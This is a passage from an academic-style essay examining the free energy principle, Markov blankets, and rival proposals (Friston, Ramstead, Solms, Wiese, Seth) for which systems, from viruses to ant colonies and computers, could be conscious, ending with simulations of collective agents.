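The blanket condition can fail only slightly. If each influence is a tenth as strong as a quantity's own tendency to return to its average, Aguilera and colleagues' formula gives a leftover correlation between inside and outside of roughly 0.005, which a modeller could reasonably ignore. But the approximation generally gets worse as the influences grow stronger, so it is a weak basis for the claim that everything that exists must have a blanket.

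*A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) adds that X-rays and gravity act on neurons without passing through the senses. One could count the neurons that an X-ray strikes as part of the boundary, but gravity acts on every neuron, so doing the same for gravity would leave no neurons inside it.

Aguilera and colleagues also argue that we can learn little from the principle about how a suitable system behaves. The derivation gives the average drift for each state of the boundary. In the three rooms, the right room's average drift is b − 2 × b/2, which is always zero. Yet when the middle room warms from 1 degree to 3, the right room's average temperature rises from 0.5 to 1.5. The average drift doesn't reflect this change because it leaves out how the system reached its present state.

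Friston and others reply that the inference appears only on average, and they compare this to the way neuroscientists average many responses to the same stimulus. Aguilera and colleagues compare it to saying that a population's behaviour maximises fitness on average, which is little help in predicting what one animal will do next. The reply also creates a difficulty for arguments about experience. If a colony feels hungry this afternoon, that is a fact about one colony at one time, and a belief that exists only as an average over many possible histories is an odd basis for such a fact.

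### From states to paths

Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accept that earlier papers were ambiguous about how the most likely state moves, but argue that Aguilera and colleagues misinterpret surprisal and free energy, particularly their slopes and minima. Friston, Da Costa and Parr had meanwhile redefined blankets in terms of sparse coupling, meaning which influences are absent. Bruineberg and colleagues comment that this takes the concept even further from Pearl's.

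A bigger change was to define blankets over paths, meaning whole histories, instead of states at one moment. In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, Beck and Ramstead (2025) concede that systems with the right pattern of influences do not generally have a blanket at steady state. They argue that the inside and outside are still independent given the boundary's complete history. This deals with Biehl and colleagues' example, because the correlation there came from earlier values of s and a, which the complete history includes.

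The example of the three rooms shows that this result needs a further condition. Beck and Ramstead's equations allow the boundary to respond to the inside and the outside at once, as the middle room does. Suppose the record shows that the middle room warmed more than usual. The heat could have come from either side, so if we learn that the right room was cold, we should raise our estimate of the left room's temperature. The end rooms are therefore dependent given the middle room's history, even though they are independent given its temperature at a single moment. The result holds if the boundary divides into a sensory part that the inside doesn't affect and an active part that the outside doesn't affect.

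The new formulation also comes with a more modest interpretation. Beck and Ramstead write that a blanket "merely indicates a possible partitioning of the system into two interacting subsystems".

### The pebble worry

If everything that lasts satisfies the principle, so does a pebble. *Between pebbles and organisms* (van Es and Kirchhoff, 2021) treats a pebble's minerals as its internal states, the pressure and temperature at its surface as sensory states, and the heat it gives off as an active state. We can then describe the pebble as minimising free energy by Bayesian inference. But if pebbles and bacteria both satisfy the principle, satisfying it does not distinguish living things from lifeless ones, let alone conscious things from unconscious ones.

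Friston and Stephan anticipated the problem in 2007 and answered that a plant exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings, while a stone is largely at equilibrium. However, some lifeless systems also keep a steady state away from equilibrium, and a caterpillar turning into a butterfly is hardly in a steady state. Friston later distinguished active from inert particles, roughly by how much their internal states vary. Van Es and Kirchhoff object that this is a difference of degree. A shingle beach has many pebbles that respond differently to heat and waves, so it varies more than one pebble does, and a complicated enough lifeless system might vary as much as a bacterium.

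Their own proposal comes from enactivism, a school of thought that explains minds through the way organisms maintain themselves. In enactivism, an autonomous system is operationally closed and precarious. It is operationally closed because each of its processes helps to sustain at least one of the others and depends on at least one of them. It is precarious because the processes would stop without this support. In a cell, for example, metabolism produces the membrane, the membrane controls what enters and leaves, and this exchange feeds the metabolism. A river and the pebble it wears into shape don't form such a system, because wearing down the pebble does nothing to keep the river flowing.

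Van Es and Kirchhoff then try to express autonomy in terms of blankets. They give each process its own blanket inside a larger one, but a beach also fits that description. They consider treating mutual support as coupling, but coupled systems can also disrupt each other. Their account also implies that if one process stops, the others stop in turn, whereas an autonomous system may survive the loss of a process if others can do the same job. They conclude that the principle can reproduce only a limited version of autonomy.

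The definition may also be too broad. A candle flame melts and vaporises wax, and the burning vapour produces the heat that vaporises more wax. Each process depends on the others, so the flame seems to qualify. A defender could add that a living thing must build its own boundary, but this requirement comes from biology, not from the free energy principle. An ant colony might well qualify, since foragers feed the larvae that become the next foragers. This would be evidence that the colony is alive, but only a biopsychist would conclude without further argument that it feels anything.

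### As-if belief and real belief

The lectern in *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness* that supposedly believes in doing nothing stays put because of its weight and its friction with the floor. A speaker might stand still behind it because she believes there is a wasp on her sleeve, and move when someone tells her the wasp has gone. Her belief responds to evidence, and it affects what she does only because she also wants to avoid a sting. We have no similar reason to ascribe a belief to the lectern.

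Friston, Wiese and Hobson distinguish three kinds of system. The first kind only behaves as if it computed with probabilistic beliefs. Describing the second kind as computing helps explain what it does. For the third kind, it is also useful to say that its internal states represent something. Friston and his colleagues don't say exactly where the first kind ends and the second begins, but they reject the view that every system with a Markov blanket really represents its surroundings, partly because it would imply that single-celled organisms have minds.

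They think the belief description has a special status in conscious systems because it leaves out details that don't matter. For example, if a belief corresponds to the average activity of a population of neurons, it makes no difference which particular neurons fire. Whether a description leaves out only irrelevant details is a reasonable test, although what a description adds to an explanation depends partly on what we already know. We can already explain how many harvester ants leave the nest by how often they meet returning foragers, so someone who ascribes a belief about the food supply to the colony needs to show what the belief adds to that explanation.

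### Finding blankets in data

Most researchers who use the free energy principle decide in advance where the blanket is. Beck and Ramstead have developed an algorithm for finding it from measurements of many small elements over time. The algorithm labels each element as part of an object's inside, its boundary or the environment. It also estimates simple laws for how the object as a whole behaves, and favours the division that makes this behaviour simplest to describe. The labels can change, so the algorithm can follow an object that moves through a medium or exchanges matter with its surroundings. A flame, for instance, moves along a fuse while the fuse's material stays where it is.

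Beck and Ramstead report that the algorithm correctly labelled the parts of a Newton's cradle (the desk toy with swinging steel balls), a burning fuse, a simulated cell and the Lorenz attractor, a butterfly-shaped pattern produced by three equations. The method addresses part of Bruineberg and colleagues' complaint, because nobody has to draw the boundary by hand. A boundary found this way could be real in the sense that a weather front is. Different people who took the same measurements would find it, and they would make worse predictions if they ignored it.

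But the result still depends on what they measure. Recordings of ants alone might give a different boundary from recordings that included scent trails, even using the simplest description of each. Beck and Ramstead also want the algorithm's divisions to agree largely with human intuition. That is a sensible check for a fuse but little help with a colony, where people's intuitions conflict.

Even a real boundary need not enclose a subject of experience, since a burning fuse has one too. The method also counts two objects as the same type if their boundaries behave in the same way, however different they are inside. If Block's nation of China controlled its artificial body exactly as you control yours, you and the nation would be the same type. A functionalist might welcome this, but Block asked whether two such systems could differ in what they feel, and we cannot answer that with a classification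 that ignores what is inside them.

### What is left if the principle is a modelling method

Some defenders have become more cautious. In 2019 Ramstead and colleagues wrote, "The claims we are making about the boundaries of cognitive systems are ontological" (quoted by Bruineberg and colleagues). In 2025 Beck and Ramstead described the principle as part of a "generalized modeling method". They keep some realist ambitions, since they still hope to carve the world at its joints, though they call this a metaphor. Van Es and Kirchhoff stay neutral about whether organisms literally perform Bayesian inference. Friston, Wiese and Hobson accept that a system really represents something only if further conditions hold.

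If the principle is a modelling method, its wide scope is not evidence that minds are widespread. Differential equations can describe both brains and bathtubs, but that doesn't show that bathtubs have minds. Beni's argument for panpsychism relied on that scope, so it loses support.

The modelling view allows that particular systems may have real beliefs. Bruineberg and colleagues regard comparing rival models of the brain as one of the principle's strongest uses. In 2019, for example, Parr and colleagues used eye tracking and magnetic recordings of brain activity to compare models of how people direct their gaze. Each model predicted both brain activity and eye movements, so the data could count against it. A biologist could similarly compare a model in which an ant colony as a whole predicts its food supply with one in which each ant follows local rules. If the first model predicted the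 results of new experiments better, that would be some evidence that the colony has beliefs, though not yet that it has feelings.

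## Proposals for which free-energy-minimising systems are conscious

If experiments showed that an ant colony has beliefs about its food supply, most theorists who start from the free energy principle would still not call it conscious on those grounds alone. Beliefs of the same kind could exist in a bacterium, or in the parts of your nervous system that control digestion, so these theorists add a further condition for consciousness. They disagree about what it should be.

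Deane (2021), in *Consciousness in active inference*, discusses the "other systems argument", according to which a theory of consciousness should identify which systems are conscious apart from awake humans. Critics complain that predictive theories of the brain cannot do this, because nobody has worked out which computations are special to conscious states. Deane replies by appealing to the models that some systems have of themselves, and several other theorists also appeal to self-models.

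### The virus and the vegan

Friston (2018), in *Am I Self-Conscious?*, starts with the simplest answer, that all inference is conscious. Natural selection would then be conscious, because the equations for how fitter variants spread through a population have the same form as equations for updating beliefs on evidence. We can therefore treat each kind of organism as a hypothesis about what can survive in a certain place. Friston thinks that a vegan, for example, is conscious but that evolution and viruses probably are not, even though we can also describe a virus's responses to its surroundings as inference.

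The vegan has a model of what would happen if she acted in different ways. The results of an action come after it, so this model has to cover the future. It also has to place the present within a longer stretch of time that includes the recent past. When she reads a menu, she can consider what she would be eating if she ordered the soup or the salad before she orders either, whereas a virus that meets a cell does nothing comparable.

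Natural selection involves alternatives too, but they are actual organisms competing in the present. Friston argues that no part of the process simulates what would happen under a different course of selection. In his terms, natural selection minimises surprisal but not expected surprisal. This contradicts Beni's claim that evolution is temporally deep. *Conscious active inference I* uses much the same test as Friston, and measures planning by how far ahead an agent looks and how many possible futures it considers.

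Friston adds that people return to the same states over much longer periods than viruses do. For example, he has a latte in the park every morning and goes to midnight mass every Christmas. This is a poor substitute for the first test, because an object can return to the same state over long periods without planning, as Halley's comet does about every 76 years.

Some clinical evidence fits the idea that consciousness depends on planning. Patients with a reduced level of consciousness may show only reflexes, which deal with the present moment. To find out whether an unresponsive patient is aware, doctors sometimes ask the patient to imagine playing tennis and look for the matching brain activity, which tests whether the patient can simulate an action. Dreams are harder to explain this way, because a dreamer has vivid experiences while hardly responding to anything. In *Sentience and the Origins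 of Consciousness*, Friston, Wiese and Hobson suggest that when sleep cuts the brain off from the senses, its existing beliefs keep generating an imaginary world, and the brain uses the time to simplify its model. If that is right, responsiveness is not a reliable sign of how much a system experiences.

It is unclear why a planning system should feel anything. Friston writes that such systems "have beliefs about what it is like to act". This sounds like Nagel's definition of consciousness, but believing something about what will happen if I raise my arm is not the same as feeling myself raise it. Friston also argues that a non-conscious version of himself could not pose the hard problem, the question of why physical processes come with experience, because it could not entertain thought experiments. But the non-conscious duplicates that philosophers imagine have all the same brain processes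 as the original, including those used to consider alternatives, so they would ask about the hard problem in the same words.

The test also seems to count too many systems as conscious. AlphaGo compared the likely results of possible moves, yet Cleeremans and colleagues hold that it experienced nothing. A company's board compares strategies for the next five years, which a newborn baby cannot do, but few people would conclude that the company is more likely than the baby to feel pain. A defender could reply that AlphaGo plans moves on a board without modelling itself as something that has to survive, and that the directors, rather than the company, do the planning. Both replies are reasonable, but each adds a requirement to the test.

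### From planning to human perception

Whyte, Seth, Friston and others have tried to make the condition precise enough for experiments. *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* proposes that a brain's conscious beliefs are those that can inform a choice between alternative actions. A belief about the exact pattern of light on your retina changes too fast to do this. A belief that there is a cup on the table lasts long enough, and is definite enough, to guide whether you reach for it or tell someone about it. On this view, the belief is conscious even if you do neither, because it could still guide the choice.

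The reason for this condition comes from how psychologists study consciousness. People in experiments report whether they saw something, and a report is a choice between alternatives, such as "yes" and "no". A model that produces reports must therefore have beliefs in a form suited to choosing. This is a good reason to link such beliefs to reports, but a weaker reason to link them to experience, because an experience that never came to guide choices would not show up in the data.

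One simulation shows how the theory could apply to sleep. The model receives short series of tones. Its lower level tracks the individual tones, while its upper level learns over ten trials which kind of series is likely. In waking people, an odd tone within a series produces an early brain response, and a series that breaks the overall pattern produces a later one, which disappears in sleep. When the modellers made the upper level less certain about how one state leads to the next, the model's late response almost vanished but its early response remained. They acknowledge that this doesn't explain why people lose consciousness in parts of sleep, and suggest that in dreamless sleep the two levels may become disconnected, which would stop the upper level's slower beliefs from having an effect.

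The theory also implies that what you experience can change only if you actively sample the world, by moving your eyes or at least by shifting your attention. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this claim. Participants look at the centre of a screen while a moving grid makes them stop seeing a stationary spot at the side, although it is still there. In the active condition, they then look towards where the spot was. In the passive condition, they keep their eyes still, and the display moves to reproduce the effect of an earlier eye movement on the retinal image. Participants press a button when they see the spot again. If they don't see it sooner in the active condition, Robinson and colleagues will count this as strong evidence against the theory.

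The opposite result would be weaker evidence for the theory, because the two rival theories in the project allow that action affects experience and may predict a difference in the same direction, though with less confidence. The experiment also cannot remove active sampling, which the theory defines broadly enough to include any deliberate adjustment of attention anywhere in the brain. This makes it hard to find a clear case of experience changing without active sampling. The teams in Melbourne and Jena were still collecting data when they wrote the protocol.

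Even a clear success for the minimal theory would not settle whether colonies or computers are conscious. Its condition is meant to be necessary and sufficient for consciousness in humans and in animals with similar brains, but whether it is necessary or sufficient in very different systems is left open. This position is admirably modest, but it means the theory answers the other systems argument only for animals with brains like ours.

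### Markovian monism and the vague boundary

Any model of how things change, even a thermostat's, covers at least a short stretch of the future. Friston, Wiese and Hobson therefore treat the difference between shallow and deep models as a matter of degree. They suggest it may be better to ask whether a system considers only one future or has to choose among several.

They call their general position Markovian monism. It is monist because it holds that there is fundamentally one type of thing, with one type of irreducible property. It is Markovian because it holds that every system with a Markov blanket has properties that help to explain minds, whether or not the system has a mind itself. Dualism, the view that mental properties are irreducible additions to physical ones, is consistent with the mathematics. But a dualist adds the mental properties separately, so the blanket no longer helps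 to explain them. The three also reject panpsychism, because it assumes experience from the start instead of using the blanket to help explain it.

Other forms of monism need more careful treatment. A panprotopsychist could say that consciousness arises from a special property, the encoding of a probability distribution. But panprotopsychists want this property to be more than structural, and Friston, Wiese and Hobson find it unclear whether encoding meets that condition. A neutral monist holds that the basic things are neither mental nor physical, and could treat the two information geometries as equally good descriptions of them. A dual-aspect monist holds that reality has a mental and a physical aspect, neither of which reduces to the other, but Friston, Wiese and Hobson think that the two geometries do reduce to each other.

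All three readings also require that every system with a blanket genuinely represents its surroundings, which Friston, Wiese and Hobson deny. Their worry about attributing minds to single-celled organisms will not persuade a biopsychist. Friston, Wiese and Hobson admit that they cannot conclusively rule out the alternatives, but they prefer a physicalist reading, on which conscious systems differ from non-conscious ones only in having more, and more complex, computational properties.

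If conscious and unconscious systems differ in degree, "conscious" is a vague word like "heap". Adding one grain of sand never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap, yet enough grains make a heap. Similarly, adding a little structure to a plainly unconscious system may never seem to make it conscious, although enough structure does. Friston, Wiese and Hobson use this to explain why people think they can imagine an exact physical copy of a person that feels nothing. People may instead be imagining a copy that differs in some seemingly unimportant way.

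This might explain the intuition, but it doesn't refute those who say they have an exact copy in mind. The comparison with heaps is also open to dispute. Once we have said where each grain of a borderline heap lies, the only question left is what to call it. Goff and Tye deny that experience has borderline cases of this kind. If they are wrong and Friston, Wiese and Hobson are right, there may be no fact about whether a colony of harvester ants feels hungry, even if we know everything about the colony.

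### Screens inside the system

Someone who wonders about her own experiences has beliefs about her beliefs. Friston, Wiese and Hobson argue that this requires a model with several levels, and so a system with Markov blankets inside its outer one. In *The inner screen model of consciousness*, Ramstead, Albarracin and others, including Friston, make this kind of inner structure a condition for consciousness.

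Each neuron has a boundary, or Markov blanket, as do small circuits of neurons, brain regions and networks of regions. Most of the information that crosses these boundaries is unconscious, so Ramstead and colleagues try to identify the boundary that matters for consciousness. They propose that it is the innermost one, which must meet two requirements. No further blanket may divide its interior at the scale in question, and its active states must alter how strongly the parts outside it influence one another. Cells deep in the brainstem release chemicals that make other neurons more or less responsive, and they suggest that these cells could be the active states of the innermost blanket.

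The second requirement is based on a link between consciousness and attention. You can feel yourself breathe, but you usually can't feel your heart beat. According to Ramstead and colleagues, the only difference is that you can attend to the sensations of breathing. They accept that we experience many things we cannot control, such as a thunderstorm, but hold that we never experience anything we could not attend to.

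This excludes most systems with a Markov blanket, including most of those in the brain. It also excludes very small things, whose behaviour is too random to look like planning. A weaker condition, which applies to any consciousness that involves even a short memory, is that the system must have at least two separable parts that exchange information across an internal boundary. Ramstead and colleagues say that all organisms, including single-celled ones, have such compartments. A bacterium could therefore meet the weaker condition, whereas they describe the stronger one in terms of brains.

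One objection is that the model puts a little observer inside the head. If a blanket is what makes something a distinct system, and the innermost blanket is the one that matters, then the conscious thing seems to be a small part of your brain and not you. Ramstead and colleagues raise this objection themselves and reply that the innermost part constitutes consciousness, but that it could not arise without the layers around it in a universe like ours. That explains why we never find the inner part on its own, but not why the whole person should be the one who has the experiences. Just as the heart is what beats even though it needs a body to keep beating, the inner part could be what has the experiences even though it needs the layers around it.

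In *How do inner screens enable imaginative experience?*, Fields, Albarracin and colleagues (2025) start from the idea that a system experiences whatever its surroundings write on its boundary. They call this reading highly deflationary, because "experience" means only that some process has left physical traces on the boundary, and their framework covers rocks as well as people. This doesn't account for imagination, since an imagined tune does not come from outside, so they add an inner screen to the system, with gates between it and the outer boundary.

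All of the system's perception takes place at the inner screen. It perceives the world when the gates are open, and only what it has itself written on the screen when they are closed. It uses the same recognition skills in both cases, so it needs no inner observer to interpret the screen. Some gates can be open while others are closed, which is how someone can drive a car while talking silently to herself. A separate control system decides which gates to open. This controller has only a rough model of how the rest of the system works, so the results of imagining something can be surprising, which is why imagination is useful.

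The design separates planning from imagination. Fields and colleagues describe a simpler system that has no inner screen but still calculates the expected free energy of its options. This system meets the minimal theory's condition for consciousness but imagines nothing, much like a person who has never been able to form mental images. Fields and colleagues propose that an inner screen is necessary for imagination, but they do not claim that it is sufficient.

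Their account also gives the controller its own boundary, and so experiences that the whole system does not share. This conflicts with anti-nesting principles, and would be an important result for group consciousness if "experience" meant felt experience. But traces on a boundary are easy to find in both parts and wholes, so the conflict may be only verbal.

In *A beautiful loop*, Laukkonen, Friston and Chandaria (2025) propose that consciousness depends on a loop instead of a screen, and they set out three conditions. The system must simulate a world, which determines what it can know or act on. Its inferences must compete to enter that simulation, and only those that fit together and reduce uncertainty in the long run get in. The system must also keep sharing the resulting beliefs with all its parts, so that its model of the world comes to include the knowledge that this model exists. A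 further model controls how much weight each layer of inference gets.

The last condition, which Laukkonen and colleagues call epistemic depth, does most to exclude simple systems. A weather service has a detailed model of the world and lets rival forecasts compete, but its model does not represent its own existence. One could object that even simple objects can refer to themselves. A street map with a sticker marking its own position does so, and nobody thinks it is conscious. Laukkonen and colleagues could answer that the map does nothing with the sticker, whereas the loop they describe runs continuously through the whole system. But this does not explain why a loop would be felt if it runs through the whole system and not if it runs in only one part.

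### Needs that the system can feel

Mark Solms, a South African neuropsychologist, thinks these theories should start with feeling rather than perception. Vision can happen unconsciously, so we can reasonably ask why seeing should involve experience. Solms argues that feelings are different, because a pain or hunger that nobody feels is not a feeling. In *The Hidden Spring* (2021), he therefore bases his theory on affect, the pleasant or unpleasant side of experience.

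A body has to keep its temperature, blood sugar and many other quantities within narrow limits. When one of them drifts out of range, free energy rises. Solms holds that an unpleasant feeling is the system registering that rise, and that relief is the system registering a fall. Feelings are useful because needs differ in kind. Being very thirsty and slightly tired is not the same as being slightly thirsty and very tired, even if the two add up to the same total, so an animal has to keep its needs apart and decide which to meet first. When it has no ready response to a situation, it can tell from how it feels whether its latest attempt is working.

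Solms places the source of feeling in the upper brainstem. Small injuries there can cause coma, and children born with almost no cortex still smile, laugh and fuss in ways that suit the situation. Fields and colleagues broadly agree with him that sensing the body comes first. They call it the most fundamental kind of experience for an organism with a nervous system, but avoid his comparison with the Freudian id.

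The theory excludes anything that has nothing at stake, including AlphaGo, whose existence did not depend on winning. The theory's weak point is the word "registering". An engineer could build a rescue robot that monitors its battery, its temperature and the wear on its joints, distinguishes the three, and decides which to deal with first. Its behaviour would be evidence of responsiveness, from which we would have to infer feeling, as we do from the children's laughter. Solms replies that feeling is what such registering is from the system's own point of view. That is a dual-aspect theory of the kind that Friston, Wiese and Hobson reject, although Friston has worked with Solms on the proposal. Solms thinks that someone could in principle build an artificial system with feelings.

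### Being a conscious system and simulating one

The rescue robot has a battery that can run out, but a program could simulate both an animal and its hunger. If the right computations are enough for consciousness, a computer that carries them out should be conscious too. Wiese and Friston (2021), in *The neural correlates of consciousness under the free energy principle*, argue that this doesn't follow, because a system can compute what a conscious being would believe without having those beliefs itself.

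Under the free energy principle, a system's beliefs are a way of describing the processes by which it persists. If your brain stopped regulating your breathing, it would soon die. A laptop that simulates your brain calculates values for an inside, a boundary and an outside, but the inside and boundary are not the laptop's own. The laptop would stay just as intact if it ran a spreadsheet instead.

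Wanja Wiese, the philosopher who wrote this paper with Friston, develops the idea into a test for machines in *Artificial consciousness* (2024). The test concerns causal flow, meaning which physical parts act on which. In the example of the three unheated rooms, heat passes directly from the right room to the middle room. An ordinary computer, which keeps its memory separate from its processor, can simulate this. One memory cell holds the temperature of the right room and another holds that of the middle room, but the first cell does not act on the second. The processor fetches both numbers, works out new ones and writes them back. The numbers change as the temperatures would, but the causal flow is quite different.

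Wiese concludes that ordinary computers can only simulate consciousness, even if a weak form of functionalism is true and the right kind of neural computation is enough for consciousness. The test still allows for artificial consciousness, because a machine whose artificial neurons were separate physical parts, each wired directly to its neighbours, could have the right causal flow. The test would also distinguish between versions of Block's nation of China. If a billion people all read the current state from satellites, the satellites work much like a central memory, whereas people who do the work of neurons by phoning one another have no such go-between.

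A functionalist will ask why it matters that signals pass through a go-between. If surgeons replaced one of your nerve fibres with a radio link through a relay station, and the signals arrived on time, you would presumably feel no different. A computer's processor is likewise a relay, except that it serves every connection in turn. Wiese has identified a real physical difference between brains and ordinary computers, and the free energy principle provides a reason to care about it, since under the principle a system's beliefs depend on the direct influences among its parts. But this is a reason to deny that the computer has the relevant beliefs, and a further argument is needed to show that it therefore lacks feelings.

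Not everyone who works with the principle accepts such a restriction. Fields and colleagues say that one could build the parts of their inner-screen design from anything capable enough, such as a lookup table or a quantum process, and the results would behave identically apart from their speed and energy use. They argue that no observer can see past a system's blanket to how it works inside. This point is sound about behaviour, but it does not show that two systems with the same behaviour have the same experiences, which is what Block and Wiese question.

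### Life as a condition

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, goes further than Wiese. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive. He thinks something more than life may also be required, so he does not claim, as biopsychists do, that every living thing is conscious.

Seth's argument, like Solms's, begins with the regulation of the body. The brain's most basic predictions are about the state of the body, and we experience them as emotions and moods. Each neuron also has to maintain itself, so we cannot separate what a brain computes from what it is made of, as we can separate a program from a computer. A simulation of a rainstorm makes nothing wet, and Seth thinks that a simulation of a brain may likewise produce no experience.

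Functionalists often reply with a thought experiment in which your neurons are replaced one at a time with silicon parts that respond in the same way. You would go on behaving as before, and it is hard to believe that your experience would fade or vanish along the way. Seth answers that we may not be entitled to imagine such parts. Some neurons may fire partly to clear the waste products of their own metabolism, and a part that fired for the same reasons would need a metabolism too. This makes a perfect replacement much less plausible, although the functionalist can say that an imperfect one would be enough.

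It is harder to show that life itself is essential. All the agreed examples of conscious beings are alive, but they also all contain carbon and have a common ancestor, and we cannot tell from the examples alone which shared feature is essential. Schwitzgebel doubts that only beings with our kind of biology feel anything, and that doubt applies here too. Seth can reply that life is a much broader category than our kind of biology, and could include creatures on other planets or organisms made in a laboratory. He thinks conscious computers are unlikely but not impossible.

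### Verdicts on five cases

Few of these theorists discuss plants, colonies or companies, so most verdicts in the table are inferences from their conditions for consciousness. The ant colony is the least settled case. In the interview that Friedman and Søvik report, Friston was unsure whether colonies consider actions they might not take. A colony has needs of its own, such as food and a safe nest, which might count towards consciousness on Solms's account. Its ants act on one another directly, as Wiese's test requires. But no small group of ants seems to adjust how all the others interact, so it is unclear what the innermost screen would be. Seth's verdict would depend largely on whether Wheeler was right to call the colony an organism.

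The condition in Wiese's row only distinguishes real from simulated consciousness, so a system can meet it without being conscious. In the table, "stated" marks a verdict that the theorists themselves give, and "inferred" marks one that follows, more or less firmly, from what they say.

| Proposal | Virus | Plant | Ant colony | Corporation | Digital computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friston: a model of the results of one's own actions | No (stated) | No, unless it compares possible actions (inferred) | Unclear (stated) | Yes, if the planning is its own (inferred) | Yes, if it plans for itself (inferred) |
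| Friston, Wiese and Hobson: enough complexity and depth, with no sharp limit | No (inferred) | Probably not (inferred) | Possibly borderline (inferred) | Possibly borderline (inferred) | Open (inferred) |
| *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference*: beliefs that can guide a choice | Open, as for all systems very unlike us (stated) | Open (stated) | Open (stated) | Open (stated) | Open (stated) |
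| Ramstead and colleagues: an innermost blanket that modulates the rest | No (inferred) | Meets the weaker condition (stated), the stronger one doubtful (inferred) | Doubtful (inferred) | Doubtful (inferred) | Possible with the right structure (inferred) |
| Laukkonen and colleagues: a world model that includes itself | No (inferred) | Probably not (inferred) | Doubtful (inferred) | Open (inferred) | Possible with the right loop (inferred) |
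| Solms: felt bodily needs | No (inferred) | Probably not (inferred) | Open (inferred) | Doubtful (inferred) | Possible if someone builds in real needs (inferred) |
| Wiese: the right causal flow | Passes, which is not enough (inferred) | Passes, which is not enough (inferred) | Passes, which is not enough (inferred) | Probably passes, which is not enough (inferred) | No, with an ordinary design (stated) |
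| Seth: life | No, if viruses are not alive (inferred) | Not excluded (inferred) | Depends on whether the colony is an organism (inferred) | No (inferred) | Unlikely (stated) |

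## Models of groups and ecosystems as single agents

Whether a colony or a company could meet these conditions depends largely on whether it has a generative model of its own, in addition to the models of its members. Several researchers have studied this by simulating groups. In a simulation, unlike in a real colony, the modellers know exactly what goes on inside every member.

### Blankets inside blankets

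A body consists of organs, an organ of cells, and a cell contains smaller parts, each with some sort of boundary. *A Multi-scale View of the Emergent Complexity of Life*, by Hesp, Ramstead and colleagues, describes the whole living world in this way. The parts of a cell have Markov blankets inside the cell's own blanket. The cells that form an organ's outer lining together make up the organ's blanket, while each keeps its own. Hesp and colleagues think the same mathematics applies at every level, including social and cultural groups.

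*Variational ecology and the physics of sentient systems* (Ramstead, Constant and colleagues, 2019) explains how to describe many small things as one larger system. One first divides the small things into individuals, each with a blanket. One then ignores what happens inside each individual, because only its blanket affects the others, and ignores the blanket's fast changes. The few slowly changing quantities that remain become the states of the larger system, and one can look for blankets among them. In a company, for example, a receptionist who takes outside calls is a sensory state, a press officer who issues statements is an active state, and an employee who deals only with colleagues is an internal state.

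This procedure does not necessarily find a group at every level. People waiting at a bus stop each have a boundary and a model of the world, but none of them mediates the others' interactions with their surroundings. The group itself needs sensory states, active states and a generative model to count as one agent under the free energy principle.

Modellers can easily put a group's goal into a model by hand. Ramstead and colleagues describe a simulation in which eight cells arrange themselves into a target shape. Every cell starts with the same model, which predicts the signals it would sense at each place in the shape, and it moves until its signals match those predictions. The sum of the cells' free energies is lowest when the shape is complete. But each cell's model contained the plan of the whole shape from the start. The sum is also not yet the free energy of a belief held by the group,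 just as adding up the debts of eight households does not make them joint borrowers.

### A school of fish with no model of its own

In *Collective behavior from surprise minimization*, Heins, Millidge and colleagues (2023) simulated schools of 50 fish-like agents whose models do not represent the group. Each agent divides its field of view into four sectors and estimates its average distance from the neighbours in each one. It expects this distance to return to a certain value. If the neighbours move away faster than the agent predicts, it turns towards them, and if they approach faster than it predicts, it turns away.

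Earlier models of schools and flocks usually had explicit rules of attraction and repulsion. The agents in Heins and colleagues' model have only expectations, yet they swim together in one direction or circle around a common centre. Heins and colleagues varied how reliable the agents assumed their senses were, and ran 500 trials for each combination of settings. As the assumed reliability increased, the schools changed from travelling to circling. When it was too high, the schools were likely to break up.

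In another experiment, only some members of a school of 30 could sense how far away a target was. The school reached the target more often when more members could sense this distance. It did best when members gave moderate weight to information about their neighbours. If they gave it too much weight, they were insensitive to what the informed members knew. If they gave it too little, the school split up and only the informed members arrived.

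In this simulation, only the individual fish have generative models, although a school that finds a target most of its members can't sense looks much like one animal with a purpose. Each fish acts by reflex, correcting errors in its present sensations without comparing possible futures. *As One and Many* (2024) suggests that one could try to fit a model to the school as if it were a single fish, but notes that it is hard to tell which members are its inside and which are its boundary.

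### A group of voters as one gambler

Their own simulation avoids this problem because they built the boundary themselves. The group plays three slot machines. One machine gives the preferred outcome 80% of the time, and the other two give it 20% of the time. One agent, the group's sensory state, observes each outcome and reports it unchanged to 4, 8, 16 or 100 internal agents, each of which votes for a machine. Another agent, the active state, counts the votes and plays a machine with a probability equal to that machine's share of the vote. No internal agent observes an outcome directly or plays a machine, so the group has a Markov blanket.

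The internal agents use active inference and already know how often each machine pays. The relevant parameter is their action precision, which measures how reliably an agent takes the option it considers best. An agent with precision near zero chooses almost at random, while one with high precision nearly always chooses the best machine.

The researchers then studied the group as a psychologist might study a person in an experiment. They estimated which action precision would best explain the group's choices if a single agent had made them, using only the outcomes the group received and the machines it played. They first tested the method on single agents whose precision they knew, and it worked well up to a precision of 1. Above that, agents chose so consistently that different values led to the same behaviour, so the researchers gave the internal agents values between 0 and 1. They ran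 four versions of the simulation.

| Version | The group's action precision |
|---|---|
| All internal agents are identical | The same as theirs |
| Internal agents differ in precision | Rises with their average, but less than in proportion |
| The machine with the most votes always wins | Rises much faster than their average, especially in large groups |
| Internal agents prefer different outcomes | Much lower |

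The voting rule can make a group far more decisive than any of its members. Suppose each of 100 agents votes for the best of three machines 60% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other two at random. If the group picks each machine with probability equal to its share of the votes, it also plays the best machine about 60% of the time. If the group always plays the machine with the most votes, it plays the best one almost every time, because the wrong votes are split between two machines and neither is likely to get the most votes.

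The version with different preferences is harder to interpret. A low precision suggests a group that knows what it wants but acts carelessly, when in fact its members want different things. *As One and Many* points out that an agent with no preference between the outcomes would also behave just like one with a very low precision. We therefore can't tell from the choices alone whether the group is careless, indifferent or divided.

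The fitted model of the group differs from its members' models only in this one number, because the researchers assumed that everything else was the same, including what the group prefers and how far ahead it looks. They name one main predecessor. *Spin glass systems as collective active inference* (Heins, Klein and colleagues, 2022) derived a group-level model mathematically from the members' activity. But that result covers a fairly special case, and the group has no direct relation to an environment.

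### Does the group of voters plan?

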